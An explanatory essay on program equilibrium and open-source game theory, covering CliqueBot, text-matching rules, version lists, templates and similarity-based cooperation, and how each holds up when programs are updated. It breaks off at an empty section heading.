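# Keeping source-code cooperation intact across software updates and version changes

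## What is source-code cooperation, and why can an update break it?

Source-code cooperation is cooperation between computer programs that can read each other's code and base their choices on what they read. Game theorists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly under the names *program equilibrium* and *open-source game theory*. Their central finding is that two such programs can cooperate where ordinary game theory predicts that neither will. The oldest and simplest method depends on the exact text of both programs. But that text often changes, because developers fix bugs and rewrite old parts, and some programs alter themselves. An update can therefore end cooperation that both sides wanted to keep, though a program that tolerates changes in the other's code too freely can be exploited.

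### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

The situation in question is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry, Albert Tucker later supplied the name and the story about prison sentences. The story is dispensable. Caspar Oesterheld, who has written much of the recent work on program equilibrium, gave a plainer version in a podcast interview with Filan, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*: each of two players can either raise their own payoff by 1 or raise the other's by 3, and each cares only about their own. Raising the other's payoff is cooperating, and raising one's own is defecting. Adding up the results gives the payoffs that Oesterheld (2022) uses in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.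 Call them the standard payoffs (the row player's comes first):

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player always gets 1 more by defecting: 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. So two self-interested players who meet once both defect and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player gains by switching alone.

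In a program game, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. If the players submit programs *p*₁ and *p*₂, the resulting actions are *p*₁(*p*₂) and *p*₂(*p*₁), and the players receive the payoffs the table assigns to that pair. A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

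Several people arrived at this idea separately. Preston McAfee set it out in an unpublished 1984 paper. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same result and learned of McAfee's paper only when his own was about to be printed. Ariel Rubinstein included a version in a 1998 book, and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, named the concept. Tennenholtz built on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions for a computer and a file that another program can open and compare with other files. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, also count model weights, company bylaws and constitutions as programs, provided that each side can inspect the other's, and people change all of these over time.

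### CliqueBot

McAfee, Howard, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz all hit on essentially the same program. Howard called his version MIRROR. The name in common use comes from Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, who called it CliqueBot because it cooperates only with the clique of programs identical to itself:

```
CliqueBot(other program):
    if other program's text = my own text:
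        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

CliqueBot is a conditional cooperator, a program that cooperates only if the other program passes some test. A conditional cooperator's acceptance set is the set of programs it cooperates with, and CliqueBot's acceptance set has only one member.

A program that refers to its own text cannot simply contain a complete copy of itself, because the copy plus any other code would be longer than the program. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by giving his programming language a built-in term, MY PROGRAM, which stands for the file it appears in. In languages without such a term, programmers can use quining, a technique by which a program reproduces its own source code.

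The first half of Howard's program consists of instructions, and the second half repeats those instructions as data. To test a counterpart, the program goes through its stored data twice. On the first pass, it checks that the counterpart's instructions match the data line by line. On the second, it checks that the counterpart's data section repeats those lines, each with the label that marks it as data. A counterpart that passes both checks has the same text as the program, which can establish this while storing only half of itself. In the dialect of BASIC that Howard used, the program is 37 lines long, with 18 lines of instructions, 18 of data and an END.

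If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, both programs cooperate, and each player gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot finds a mismatch and defects, so the deviating player gets 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating. Neither player can gain by deviating, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This is Tennenholtz's whole proof, and it covers every possible deviation because CliqueBot compares only the programs' text, regardless of what the other program would do.

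CliqueBot is also unexploitable, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with a program that defects against it. It cooperates only with copies of itself, and they cooperate back.

Howard imagined a tournament in which five copies of CliqueBot and five unconditional defectors all play one another once. With the standard payoffs (his own were slightly different), each defector earns 1 point in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot earns 3 points against each of the other four copies and 1 against each defector, for a total of 17.

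### One added comment

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the central example. Suppose Ann and Bob have both submitted CliqueBot and are getting 3 each. Bob then adds a comment to his program, a note for human readers that the computer skips. Each program now compares the other's text with its own, finds a difference and defects. Both players' payoffs fall from 3 to 1, which neither of them wanted.

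In Howard's tournament the same edit to one of the five CliqueBots would bring its total down from 17 to 9, level with the unconditional defectors, and would cost each of the other four CliqueBots 2 points. (Howard did not consider this case, but the arithmetic is the same as his.)

Nearly any other change to the text breaks cooperation just as the comment does. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld gives the examples of an extra space and a program that states the same rule in reverse: "if the texts differ, defect, else cooperate". Critch points out that a program in C++ and its equivalent in Python will defect against each other. Levine (2026) stresses in *Math for AI Safety* that the match has to be exact to the byte. Howard treats any stored data that a program uses as part of the program, so a CliqueBot that consults a record of its past games becomes a different program each time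 the record grows. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

Bob's edit changed his program's behaviour as well as its text. The old version cooperated with Ann's program, but the new version defects against it because "my own text" now refers to a different text. Filan makes this point about the two ways of ordering the if-clause, which express the same idea but behave differently against the same opponents. Updating a self-comparing program therefore changes both what others read and which programs it accepts. Repairing only one of these is not enough. If Ann's program were rewritten to accept Bob's new text while Bob's still accepted only exact copies, Ann would get 0.

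A careless update can also hurt the player who makes it. Howard notes that anyone can create a rival version of his program by inserting extra spaces in a line and changing the corresponding line of stored data to match. Suppose Bob inserts the spaces but forgets to change the data. His program still contains a description of the old version, so it recognises Ann's program and cooperates. Ann's program detects the extra spaces and defects. Bob gets 0 and Ann gets 4, though neither tried to cheat. Howard doesn't discuss this case, but it follows directly from his listing. It cannot happen with Tennenholtz's built-in term MY PROGRAM, which always refers to the current file.

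### Why the equilibrium punishes harmless changes

CliqueBot's cooperation is stable because a player who changes anything in the program loses by it. But this also means that CliqueBot treats a copy of itself with an added comment exactly as it would treat a program that always defects. The programs in Tennenholtz's more general theorem, which covers games with any number of players, have the same problem. They also compare texts, and when one player's text doesn't match, even if the only difference is a comment, the others choose the actions that hold that player's payoff down as far as possible.

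Yet the equilibrium does not need so much punishment. To keep Bob from deviating, Ann's program only has to ensure that no alternative earns him more than 3, and he can earn more than 3 only by defecting while her program cooperates. Her program could therefore cooperate with any program that would cooperate back, without giving Bob a reason to deviate. CliqueBot defects against such programs if their text differs from its own, because comparing texts is easy and determining whether a program would cooperate back is hard. This does no harm as long as nobody ever changes a program, which may be why the early papers did not pursue the matter.

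Once programs do change, the cost becomes real, and it helps to have names for the two sorts of change. A faithful update is a change of code after which the program still cooperates with those counterparts that cooperate with it. A hostile update is a change of code made so as to defect against a counterpart that still cooperates. Any rule for dealing with updates can go wrong in two ways:

- It can reject a faithful update. Cooperation then breaks down, and once both programs defect, each player gets 1 instead of 3.
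- It can accept a hostile update. The player who accepts it gets 0 instead of 3, and the player who made it gets 4.

CliqueBot avoids the second error, but only by making the first every time. A program that cooperates unconditionally does the reverse. In 1988, Howard called it a genuine problem how to cooperate with a wider range of opponents without becoming open to exploitation.

Suppose Ann's program meets a counterpart that has been updated, and the update has probability *q* of being hostile. Rejecting the counterpart yields 1 whether or not the update is hostile, assuming the counterpart defects in return. Accepting it yields 3 if the update is not hostile and 0 if it is. The average is 3(1 − *q*), which is more than 1 whenever *q* is below two thirds. On these numbers, it might seem that accepting can be the better choice even when the update is more likely than not to be hostile.

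This sum treats *q* as fixed, but *q* can change with Ann's rule for accepting updates, which Bob can read in her program. If the rule accepts every update, Bob can raise his payoff from 3 to 4 by making his next update hostile, and a self-interested Bob will do so. Leniency is safe only to the extent that the test rejects hostile updates or something outside the game keeps Bob from writing them.

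### When the code changes

In the cases so far, the counterpart's program has changed between encounters. Ann's program ran against one version of Bob's last week and runs against another today. It has to evaluate the new source code, and its conclusions about the old version may not carry over.

Ann's own program changes too. A later version of a program is its successor, whether the developer or the program itself writes it. The successor has to pass tests that other people designed for its predecessor, and its own test may have changed, as Bob's did when he added the comment. If Ann installs the new version on some machines before others, her old and new CliqueBots will defect against each other, even though they serve the same person.

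A program can also change within a single encounter, after the other program has read its code but before it runs. Bob could show Ann's program a perfect copy of CliqueBot and then run a program that defects, leaving Ann with 0 and Bob with 4. A stricter test would not help Ann, because Bob can run different code from the code she tested. CliqueBot is therefore unexploitable only if the text a program reads is the text that runs. Tennenholtz's setting guarantees this, since one computer receives both files, compares them and executes them. When each player runs a program on their own machine, something else has to guarantee it.

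The standard theory does not model any of these changes. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) defines a game in which each player picks a program, the programs run on one another's code, the players collect their payoffs, and the game ends. Duclaux and colleagues use the same one-shot form in late 2026. A player in these models may consider submitting a different program, but only as a deviation, and the theorems show that deviating would not raise the player's payoff. The theorems were proved for another purpose, so to apply them to updates, one has to treat each version as a separate program and ask how every pair of versions would play.

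Researchers have looked for programs that depend less on the exact wording of the other program's code. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, judged the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice, and others had reached similar conclusions before him. "Robust" still has no agreed formal definition; he told Filan that it names an intuition many people find compelling. Two of the resulting programs, FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot, matter most for updates. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it. ε-grounded FairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the other program and copies its action.

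## How much change can a text-matching rule tolerate before it can be exploited?

CliqueBot compares every character of the two programs, so it rejects Bob's program over a comment. The obvious fix is a looser rule. Ann's program could ignore comments, accept several texts instead of one, or only check for an agreed phrase. Each of these rules enlarges the acceptance set, and Ann's safety depends on which programs are added rather than how many.

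### The acceptance-set condition

Suppose that Ann's and Bob's programs cooperate with each other, so that each player gets 3, but Ann's acceptance set also contains a program *d* that defects against hers. If Bob submits *d* instead, Ann's program still cooperates, so Bob gets 4 and Ann gets 0. Bob gains by switching, so a single such program in Ann's acceptance set is enough to keep the original pair from being a program equilibrium.

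The converse also holds, because Bob can get more than 3 only by defecting while Ann's program cooperates. So two programs that cooperate with each other form a program equilibrium exactly when neither can be exploited. Duclaux and colleagues use this argument for a pair of FairBots.

Duclaux and colleagues also prove a theorem close to the first half of the condition. They say a player has undetectable deviations if every program the player could submit has a substitute that takes any action the player likes and looks the same to the opponent. When both players have undetectable deviations, the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. The theorem assumes a substitute for every program, but a single substitute is enough to upset a particular cooperative pair. The theorem is meant for programs that receive only partial information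 about each other, but a loose text match is much the same, because Ann's program disregards some of Bob's text after reading it all.

### Ignoring layout and wording

The mildest way to loosen the rule is to delete spaces and comments from both texts before comparing them. Ann's program then accepts Bob's new version despite the added comment. Bob's new version also accepts Ann's program, because it deletes the comment from its own text before comparing.

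A defector can get in only if the deleted characters affect what the program does. In most programming languages extra spaces don't, as van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) note in *Program equilibrium—a program reasoning approach*. Python is an exception, because there the indentation of a line determines whether it belongs to the if-clause above it. Suppose both programs end like this:

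```
action = Cooperate
if stripped(other program) != stripped(my own text):
    record_mismatch()
    action = Defect
return action
```

If Bob moves the fourth line to the left margin, his program defects every time. The two texts are still identical when spaces are removed, so Ann's program cooperates and she gets 0.

Comparing syntax trees avoids this mistake. A syntax tree is the structure a compiler builds from a program's text, and it records which instructions belong to which clause but leaves out the layout. Ann's program can also normalise the trees, for instance by giving all variables standard names and putting every if-clause in a standard order. It would then accept a program that states CliqueBot's rule in reverse. (A translation from Python into C++ would still fail, since the two languages produce different trees.)

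Each normalising step assumes that two forms behave alike, and if one of these assumptions is false, a defector may pass the check. For example, swapping two instructions is harmless only if neither affects the other. A tree can also refer to code that it doesn't contain. If both programs call a comparison routine from a separate file, Bob can change that file without changing his program. Howard's convention that stored data counts as part of the program would prevent this if it also covered such files, but then those files would all have to match too.

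Careful text matching can accept infinitely many versions of a program without any risk of exploitation. In *Mutual Cooperation and Unilateral Altruism in a One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Nakayama starts from one program and adds redundant instructions, which change its text but not its behaviour. With two such instructions to choose from, *n* additions can produce 2ⁿ different programs. Nakayama calls two programs kin if they have a common ancestor, and shows that a program can always check for kinship in a finite number of steps. Every program has a code number, and a descendant's number is never lower than its ancestor's, so the search for a common ancestor can stop at the lower of the two programs' numbers.

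Nakayama's program cooperates with its kin and defects against everything else. All its kin behave identically, so they all cooperate with one another, and an outsider gets at most 1 against any of them. The family is therefore as stable as CliqueBot, although it accepts infinitely many programs. The result carries over directly to versions that differ only by edits a fixed procedure can recognise as idle, though Nakayama wasn't writing about updates.

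### Why no rule can recognise every harmless rewrite

Ideally, Ann's program would accept every program that behaves as it does, no matter how different the text is. Van der Hoek and colleagues consider giving the programming language a built-in function that returns the meaning of a text, so that CliqueBot could compare meanings. They dismiss the idea as unrealistic.

The obstacle is Rice's theorem. It applies to any property of a program's behaviour, as opposed to its text, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

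The reason is that, for any computation H, we can write a program that first runs H and then does whatever Ann's program would do. This new program behaves exactly like Ann's if H finishes, but never chooses an action if H runs forever. A procedure that could always determine whether a program behaves like Ann's could therefore determine whether any given H finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every H.

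Banning programs that run forever doesn't help. Bob could write a program that runs H for as many steps as its opponent's text has characters. If H has finished by then, the program does the opposite of what Ann's would do, and otherwise it does the same as Ann's. This program always stops, but it behaves like Ann's against every opponent only if H never finishes.

Rice's theorem still allows a cautious text-matching rule, which accepts some of the programs that behave like Ann's and no others. Such a rule must reject infinitely many harmless rewrites of her program. If it rejected only finitely many, someone could add them as a list of exceptions, and the resulting rule would accept exactly the programs that behave like Ann's, but the theorem shows that no rule can do this.

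Some of Cooper and colleagues' programs need to determine whether an opponent's choice depends on its private random numbers. By the same theorem, no procedure can do this in general, so they use a cautious rule that checks whether the opponent reads those numbers at all. The rule wrongly rejects an opponent that reads the numbers but ignores them.

A rewrite that the rule fails to recognise may do worse than a program that always defects. Nakayama proves that some program outside the family behaves exactly like the family's members. It cooperates with all of them, but they don't recognise it, so they defect against it. It also defects against its own copies. Nakayama calls this program altruistic. An update like this would keep the old behaviour, including cooperation with the old versions, and would get 0 against every one of them. A developer whose update falls outside the recognised edits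 would do better to make it defect against the old versions, for a payoff of 1.

### Lists look backwards only

With a list of approved versions, the accepted programs don't have to be alike. Ann's program stores several texts and cooperates with any program that matches one of them exactly. It can accept any update, even a complete rewrite in another language, as long as someone has examined the new text and added it to the list.

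A single mistaken entry on the list can let a defector in, and such mistakes are easy to make. Suppose Ann and Bob have both been running CliqueBot, and Ann installs a new version that accepts its own copies and, for compatibility, the old CliqueBot. Bob's old CliqueBot defects against the new version, which cooperates, so Ann gets 0. Barasz and colleagues warn that the programs on a list must cooperate back with the variant that carries the list. Adding an entry creates a new variant, which the other programs may not treat as they treated the old one.

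A program called JustBot has a subtler form of this fault. JustBot contains a fixed copy of FairBot's code and cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates only with that exact text will pass the test and then defect against JustBot. An updated program makes the same error if it still checks how counterparts treat its predecessor.

Even a list without mistakes cannot include versions that have not been written yet. Ann can list the old version's text in the new version, but she could not have listed the new version's text in the old one. Mutual cooperation requires each version to accept the other, so a program that accepts only exact copies of itself and texts that existed when its author wrote it will never cooperate with a later version. The later version should leave that program off its own list, since accepting it yields 0 and rejecting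 it yields 1.

The players can avoid this problem by changing both programs together. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that people who can talk beforehand can simply agree on a text. He expects much more difficulty when they write their programs independently and at different times, particularly if the programs do more than play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Circular hashes and mutual reference

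Ann might instead plan ahead and write two versions at once, each listing the other. They cannot both contain the other's full text, because each would then have to be longer than the other. Listing a hash instead of the full text seems to solve this. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces an unrelated fingerprint.

Hashes solve the problem of length but leave a circular dependency. To finish version 1, Ann needs the hash of version 2. She can calculate that only from the finished text of version 2, which has to contain the hash of version 1. She could guess a hash for version 2, put it into version 1, calculate version 1's hash, put that into version 2, and check whether version 2's hash matches her guess. With a 256-bit hash, each guess has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of being right, so she would need about 10⁷⁷ attempts on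 average.

Each program can, however, work out the other's text without storing it. Howard remarks that his self-recognising program can easily be turned into two programs, P and Q, that cooperate with each other though neither recognises itself. He doesn't explain how, but one method is to make the two texts identical except for a single letter. P reproduces its own text by quining, changes the letter, and compares the result with its counterpart's text. Q does the same in reverse. If P and Q need to do different jobs, each can contain the instructions for both, with the letter selecting which to run.

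Ann could use this method to prepare for an update she has already written, but not for a bug fix that nobody has thought of yet, because version 1 would have to contain the fix.

### Templates with free parameters

A template is a fixed text with some places left blank. A program built on one accepts any counterpart that matches the fixed part, whatever fills the blanks, so it can accept versions that don't exist yet. Howard sketched a very permissive case, in which a program compares only the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two programs can then cooperate even if everything else differs, and they can keep records of past games as long as the subroutine doesn't use those records. Most ordinary maintenance would pass this test, and old and new versions would accept each other.

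A defector can exploit the parts of a program that the template leaves blank. In Bob's program, that code might run the approved subroutine, receive the answer "cooperate", and defect anyway. Howard proposed checking which subroutine the other program uses for the game, but this depends on the program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies. To be safe, the template must also fix how the subroutine's answer determines the program's action and prevent the other code from interfering.

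Blanks that affect the decision need even more care. Suppose Ann breaks the circle of hashes by splitting each program into code and a list of approved hashes, where each hash covers only the code. She can finish both versions' code, calculate both hashes, and then fill in both lists. If her program cooperates whenever the hash of the counterpart's code is on its list, Bob can exploit it by keeping the approved code and emptying his list. Ann's program still cooperates because the hash of his code is on its list, but his program defects because its list is empty.

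Requiring the counterpart's list to also contain the hash of one's own code closes this gap. Both programs then check the same two facts, so they either both cooperate or both defect. This works only if all the approved code applies the two-part test. It also removes the problem with time, because Ann can add a new version to an old version's list without changing the old version's hash.

No published theorem addresses templates for updates, but the acceptance-set condition requires every program that fits the template to cooperate with every other, however their authors fill in the blanks. Someone has to prove this before the template is used. The proof then covers every later version that fits the template.

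### Version ranges and markers

A version range is looser still. Ann's program might accept any counterpart whose first line reads "CliqueBot", followed by a version number from 2.0 up to but not including 3.0. Package managers, which install software components, commonly choose updates this way. Ann's program would accept every later release in the range, whatever has changed in it. It would also accept a program that always defects if Bob writes "CliqueBot 2.7" at the top. Nothing ties the number to the code below it, so the range protects Ann only if someone she trusts controls who may issue the numbers.

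If Ann's program cooperates with any program that contains an agreed marker string, every update that keeps the string passes, however much else changes. This rule resembles the green-beard effect in biology, in which a gene gives its carriers a conspicuous label and also makes them altruistic towards others with the label. A mutant that has the label without the altruism can exploit the rest. Howard considers his own self-recognising programs immune to this because their label is the gene itself, which for CliqueBot means the entire program. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which the winning program seems to have contained the words that others were checking for and defected anyway.

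Suppose that, in a tournament like Howard's, five programs that trust the marker and one defector that carries it all play one another once. Each of the five scores 3 against each of the other four and 0 against the defector, for a total of 12, while the defector scores 20. If the five were CliqueBots instead, the defector would score 5 and each CliqueBot 13.

### Are lists good enough?

Barasz and colleagues concluded that a list or schema (here called a template) leaves CliqueBot's problem "patched somewhat, but not cured". They call the resulting cooperation brittle and opaque because it takes a fixed circle of cooperators as given and leaves all the reasoning about who belongs in it outside the program. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) reports that Patrick LaVictoire (one of Barasz's co-authors) and colleagues similarly thought exact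 matching too fragile for practical use.

Van der Hoek and colleagues are right that the reasoning happens outside the list. A list contains conclusions without the reasons for them, and it cannot help with a version that nobody has examined. But this is a serious defect only if nobody is available to examine new versions. Comparing texts is fast and, as they grant, simple to implement. Lists are also easy to audit, because an auditor can see exactly which programs Ann's program will cooperate with and check them one at a time. If the reasons are unclear, a written record kept beside the list can supply them.

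The main drawback is upkeep. Suppose Ann has ten versions in service, all using the two-part test. When Bob releases a new version, someone has to review its code once and add its hash to ten lists, and Bob has to add the hashes of Ann's ten versions to his own list. Two organisations that talk to each other and release new versions twice a year could manage that easily, but the review would be too slow for programs that rewrite themselves every hour.

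A template needs no such upkeep, but it helps only while the fixed part stays the same. If Bob repairs the subroutine that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, his new version no longer matches the template, and Ann's program will defect against it even if the repair was harmless.

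## Is it enough that the new version resembles the old one?

A template rejects Bob's repaired subroutine however small the repair is. Under a looser rule, a program would measure how much the new version differs from the old one and keep cooperating if the difference is small. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, worked out when self-interested players can rely on such a rule. Each program in their setting receives only a number that measures how different the two programs are, and doesn't see the other's code.

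### The diff meta game

Oesterheld and colleagues call this setting a diff meta game, where "diff" is short for difference. Each player submits a program, some measure scores how different the two are, and each program receives a score and chooses an action. A mediator who wants the players to cooperate could supply the score. The programs might also get similar information themselves, for instance by noticing that they come from the same code base.

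The simplest strategy is a threshold: cooperate if the reading is at most θ, and otherwise defect. In the paper's main example the players can submit only programs of this kind, so two programs can differ only in their thresholds. The reading is the gap between the thresholds plus some random noise *Z*:

reading = |θ(Ann) − θ(Bob)| + *Z*

Each program gets its own *Z*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If Ann's threshold is 1/2 and Bob's is 3/4, the gap is 1/4. Ann's program then cooperates when its *Z* is at most 1/4, which happens a quarter of the time, and Bob's cooperates when its *Z* is at most 1/2, which happens half the time.

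If both thresholds are 1, the gap is zero and the noise never pushes a reading above 1, so both programs always cooperate and each player gets 3. To see why this is an equilibrium, suppose Bob lowers his threshold to 1 − δ, where δ is at most 1/2, so that the gap becomes δ. His program cooperates when δ + *Z* is at most 1 − δ, which has probability 1 − 2δ, and Ann's cooperates when δ + *Z* is at most 1, which has probability 1 − δ. Under the standard payoffs, Bob gains 2δ from his own extra defection and loses 3δ from Ann's, which leaves him with 3 − δ. Cutting his threshold by more than 1/2 is worse, because his program already defects every time while Ann's cooperates less and less. Raising his threshold doesn't help either, because his program cooperates as much as before and the gap makes Ann's cooperate less.

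When Bob lowers his threshold, his defection grows twice as fast as Ann's because the change both widens the gap and makes his own program stricter. The equilibrium therefore requires that cooperating help the other player at least twice as much as it hurts the player who cooperates. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when this holds, the example has two kinds of equilibrium. Either both players choose the same threshold, above 0 and at most 1, or neither threshold is above 0 and both programs always defect.

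Under this rule, a small error in an update lowers payoffs only slightly. If Bob's new release has a threshold of 0.95 instead of 1, Ann's program still cooperates 95% of the time and Bob's cooperates 90% of the time. Bob averages 2.95 and Ann 2.75. With two CliqueBots, the same change would have dropped both payoffs to 1.

### Why the tolerance needs noise

In this example, the tolerance depends on noise. Without it, if both thresholds are 1 again, Bob can lower his to 0.4. The gap of 0.6 is within Ann's threshold but outside his own, so her program cooperates, his defects, and he gets 4. This works against any positive threshold, since Bob only has to go slightly below half of it. The only cooperative equilibrium left is for both thresholds to be exactly zero, and a program with that threshold cooperates only with exact copies, as CliqueBot does. (The paper charts the outcomes without noise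 but doesn't draw this conclusion, which follows from the cooperation rule.) With noise, no distance lets Bob be sure that Ann's program will cooperate while his defects.

The shape of the noise matters, but the amount does not, because doubling both the noise and the thresholds leaves every payoff unchanged. If the noise has no upper limit, as with a normal distribution, some readings will exceed any threshold, and full cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. When cooperation is worth exactly twice its cost and the noise is normally distributed, the players can cooperate at most half the time.

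The reading also has to be hard to tamper with. Oesterheld and colleagues consider players who can sometimes force it to zero. Suppose Bob submits a program that always defects, and his tampering succeeds with probability *m*. Under the standard payoffs, he gets 4 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails, an average of 1 + 3*m*. That is more than the 3 he would get from honest cooperation when *m* exceeds two thirds.

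### Similar text or similar behaviour?

So far the measure has been given, and it has compared the only thing that could vary. For real programs, someone has to choose the measure. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome that gives each player at least as much as they can guarantee themselves, some measure makes that outcome an equilibrium. But the measure in their proof is 0 for the intended pair of programs and 1 for any other pair, so it still requires an exact match, which the measure now checks instead of the programs. At the other extreme, a measure that gives every pair the same value supports only the equilibria of the ordinary game.

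With these payoffs, if Bob's program becomes more likely to defect by some amount, he gains that amount but loses three times the resulting drop in Ann's cooperation. To deter him, a useful measure must therefore ensure that every change he could make reduces her program's cooperation by at least a third as much as it reduces his program's.

A measure of textual difference fails this test. Suppose both programs are 1,000 characters long, and Bob's contains this rule:

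```
if difference < limit:
    return Cooperate
else:
    return Defect
```

If Bob changes `<` to `>` in his program, it defects against everything that resembles it, including Ann's program, even though 99.9% of the text is the same. A noiseless measure that counts differing characters would accept this update at any tolerance of one character or more, so only an exact match is safe. Adding noise doesn't solve the problem. To deter Bob, a one-character difference would have to cut Ann's cooperation by a third, and at that rate a three-character comment would end it. A faithful translation from Python into C++ would differ in almost every character, even though it behaves the same.

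Measuring behaviour is better, though the measure can still miss the behaviour that matters. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse programs whose probability of cooperating falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the reading rises from 0 to *a*. The measure takes the difference between the two programs' probabilities of cooperating at each reading from 0 to *K* and averages it over that whole range. The noise lies between 0 and ε. Two identical programs of this kind are in equilibrium if and only if

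1 + *aK*/ε ≤ *G*

where *G* is the value of cooperation to the other player, 3 under the standard payoffs. With *a* = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, for example, *K* can be at most 1.

A large *K* is dangerous because the readings that occur fall in a band only ε wide. Bob can confine his change to that band, where it has little effect on a measure that also averages over readings that never occur. Updates raise the same problem. If Ann's measure averages Bob's behaviour over 1,000 counterparts, an update that makes Bob defect against Ann alone moves the average by a thousandth. The measure has to compare how the programs behave in the encounter at hand.

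Developers can't assume that programs will respond only to sound measures of similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models a similarity score before a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Six cooperated every time once the score reached a level between 60% and 80%. In a follow-up with five models, two still responded to high scores that supposedly came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses.

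### Cooperation under a thousand updates

Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether programs can learn this kind of cooperation, using small neural networks with 8,964 parameters each. The networks played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation comes in degrees, with payoffs of −1 each for full mutual cooperation and −5 each for full mutual defection. The experimenters measured the difference between the two networks by averaging the distance between their outputs on a set of sample inputs, and they added noise to this measure. Training adjusted one network to raise its own payoff while the other stayed fixed, then did the reverse, for 1,000 rounds. The process resembled a long series of software updates, since each turn was in effect a self-interested update against the counterpart's current version.

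From random starting points, this almost always led to mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26 over 26 runs. The experimenters then tried training each network beforehand to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated networks, which taught it to cooperate with the copies and defect against the random networks. Networks prepared this way were still partly cooperating at the end of 26 of 28 runs, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

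The networks cooperated almost fully before the self-interested updates began. They soon lost some of that cooperation, but the decline usually stopped well short of mutual defection. The two players also lost about equally, with final payoffs that differed by only 0.04 on average. This fits another of the paper's theorems, by which the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma pays both players equally. The theorem requires a measure that treats the players alike, is lowest for exact copies, and gives little information about programs that are far apart.

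### When only the family name is known

Often Ann's program would not even have a measured distance. It might have only the name of the company that made Bob's program, or of the family of AI models it belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues represent this partial information as a belief, which lists the programs Bob might have submitted and gives each a probability. A *transparency map* determines which belief Ann's program receives for each program Bob could submit. The result is the usual program game if the belief always assigns probability 1 to the program Bob submitted, and the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma if the belief is the same whatever he submits.

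Their theorem about undetectable deviations belongs to this model. A substitute for one of Bob's programs must leave Ann's program with the same belief as the original did, and must respond to the belief it receives with whichever action Bob wants. If both players always have such substitutes, the pure equilibria (those in which neither player randomises between programs) produce only the outcomes of the ordinary game, in this case mutual defection.

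Suppose Ann's program is told only that its counterpart belongs to a family called Heron. It cooperates with Heron 3, which cooperates back. Bob then releases Heron 4, which defects in the same situation. Ann's program gets the same input as before, so it still cooperates. Bob's payoff rises from 3 to 4, so the original pair was not an equilibrium. The argument works whatever rule Ann's program applies to the name, because the update doesn't change the name.

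Cooperation fails even if only Bob can deviate undetectably. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in a pure equilibrium, a player who can do this always plays a best reply to the other's action, so Bob defects. Ann would then get 0 by cooperating, but she can guarantee herself at least 1 by submitting a program that always defects, so in equilibrium she defects too.

Oesterheld and colleagues reach the same result for arbitrary labels. If each player chooses a tag between 1 and 100, and separately chooses a program that responds to the other player's tag, both programs always defect in every equilibrium.

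A family name can still be useful, however. The theorem requires every name to cover at least two programs, one for each action. If a name can belong to only one program, as with a hash of its full text, Bob can't substitute another program under that name. He also can't substitute a defector if someone Ann trusts controls who may use the name and keeps defectors out, as with version numbers.

Tests of behaviour have the same problem. If Ann knows only how Bob's program responded to certain test inputs, he can change its response to any other input without her noticing. Duclaux and colleagues point out that such testing deters him only if his program cannot distinguish a real encounter from a test.

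### A FairBot that works from probabilities

A cautious program might still try to make use of an uncertain belief. Duclaux and colleagues adapt FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that the other will, by having it check every candidate on the list:

```
ThresholdFairBot(belief, caution):
    total = 0
    for each program p in belief:
        if I find a proof that p cooperates with me:
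            total = total + probability of p
    if total >= caution:
        return Cooperate
    else:
        return Defect
```

Suppose the belief gives four versions of Heron a probability of 1/4 each, and Ann's program can prove that three of them cooperate with it. Those three have a total probability of 0.75, so with a caution level of 0.7, Ann's program cooperates. If Bob submitted the fourth version, Ann gets 0. Ordinary FairBot is unexploitable because its proof is about the program it actually faces. The proofs Ann's program finds are also correct, but they may not cover the program Bob submitted.

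The definition has another gap, because each proof shows what a candidate does only when it is certain that it faces Ann's program. In the actual game, Bob's program may also be uncertain about hers, and it may act differently as a result. So Ann can get 0 even if Bob's program is one of the three that passed.

### How much transparency is enough?

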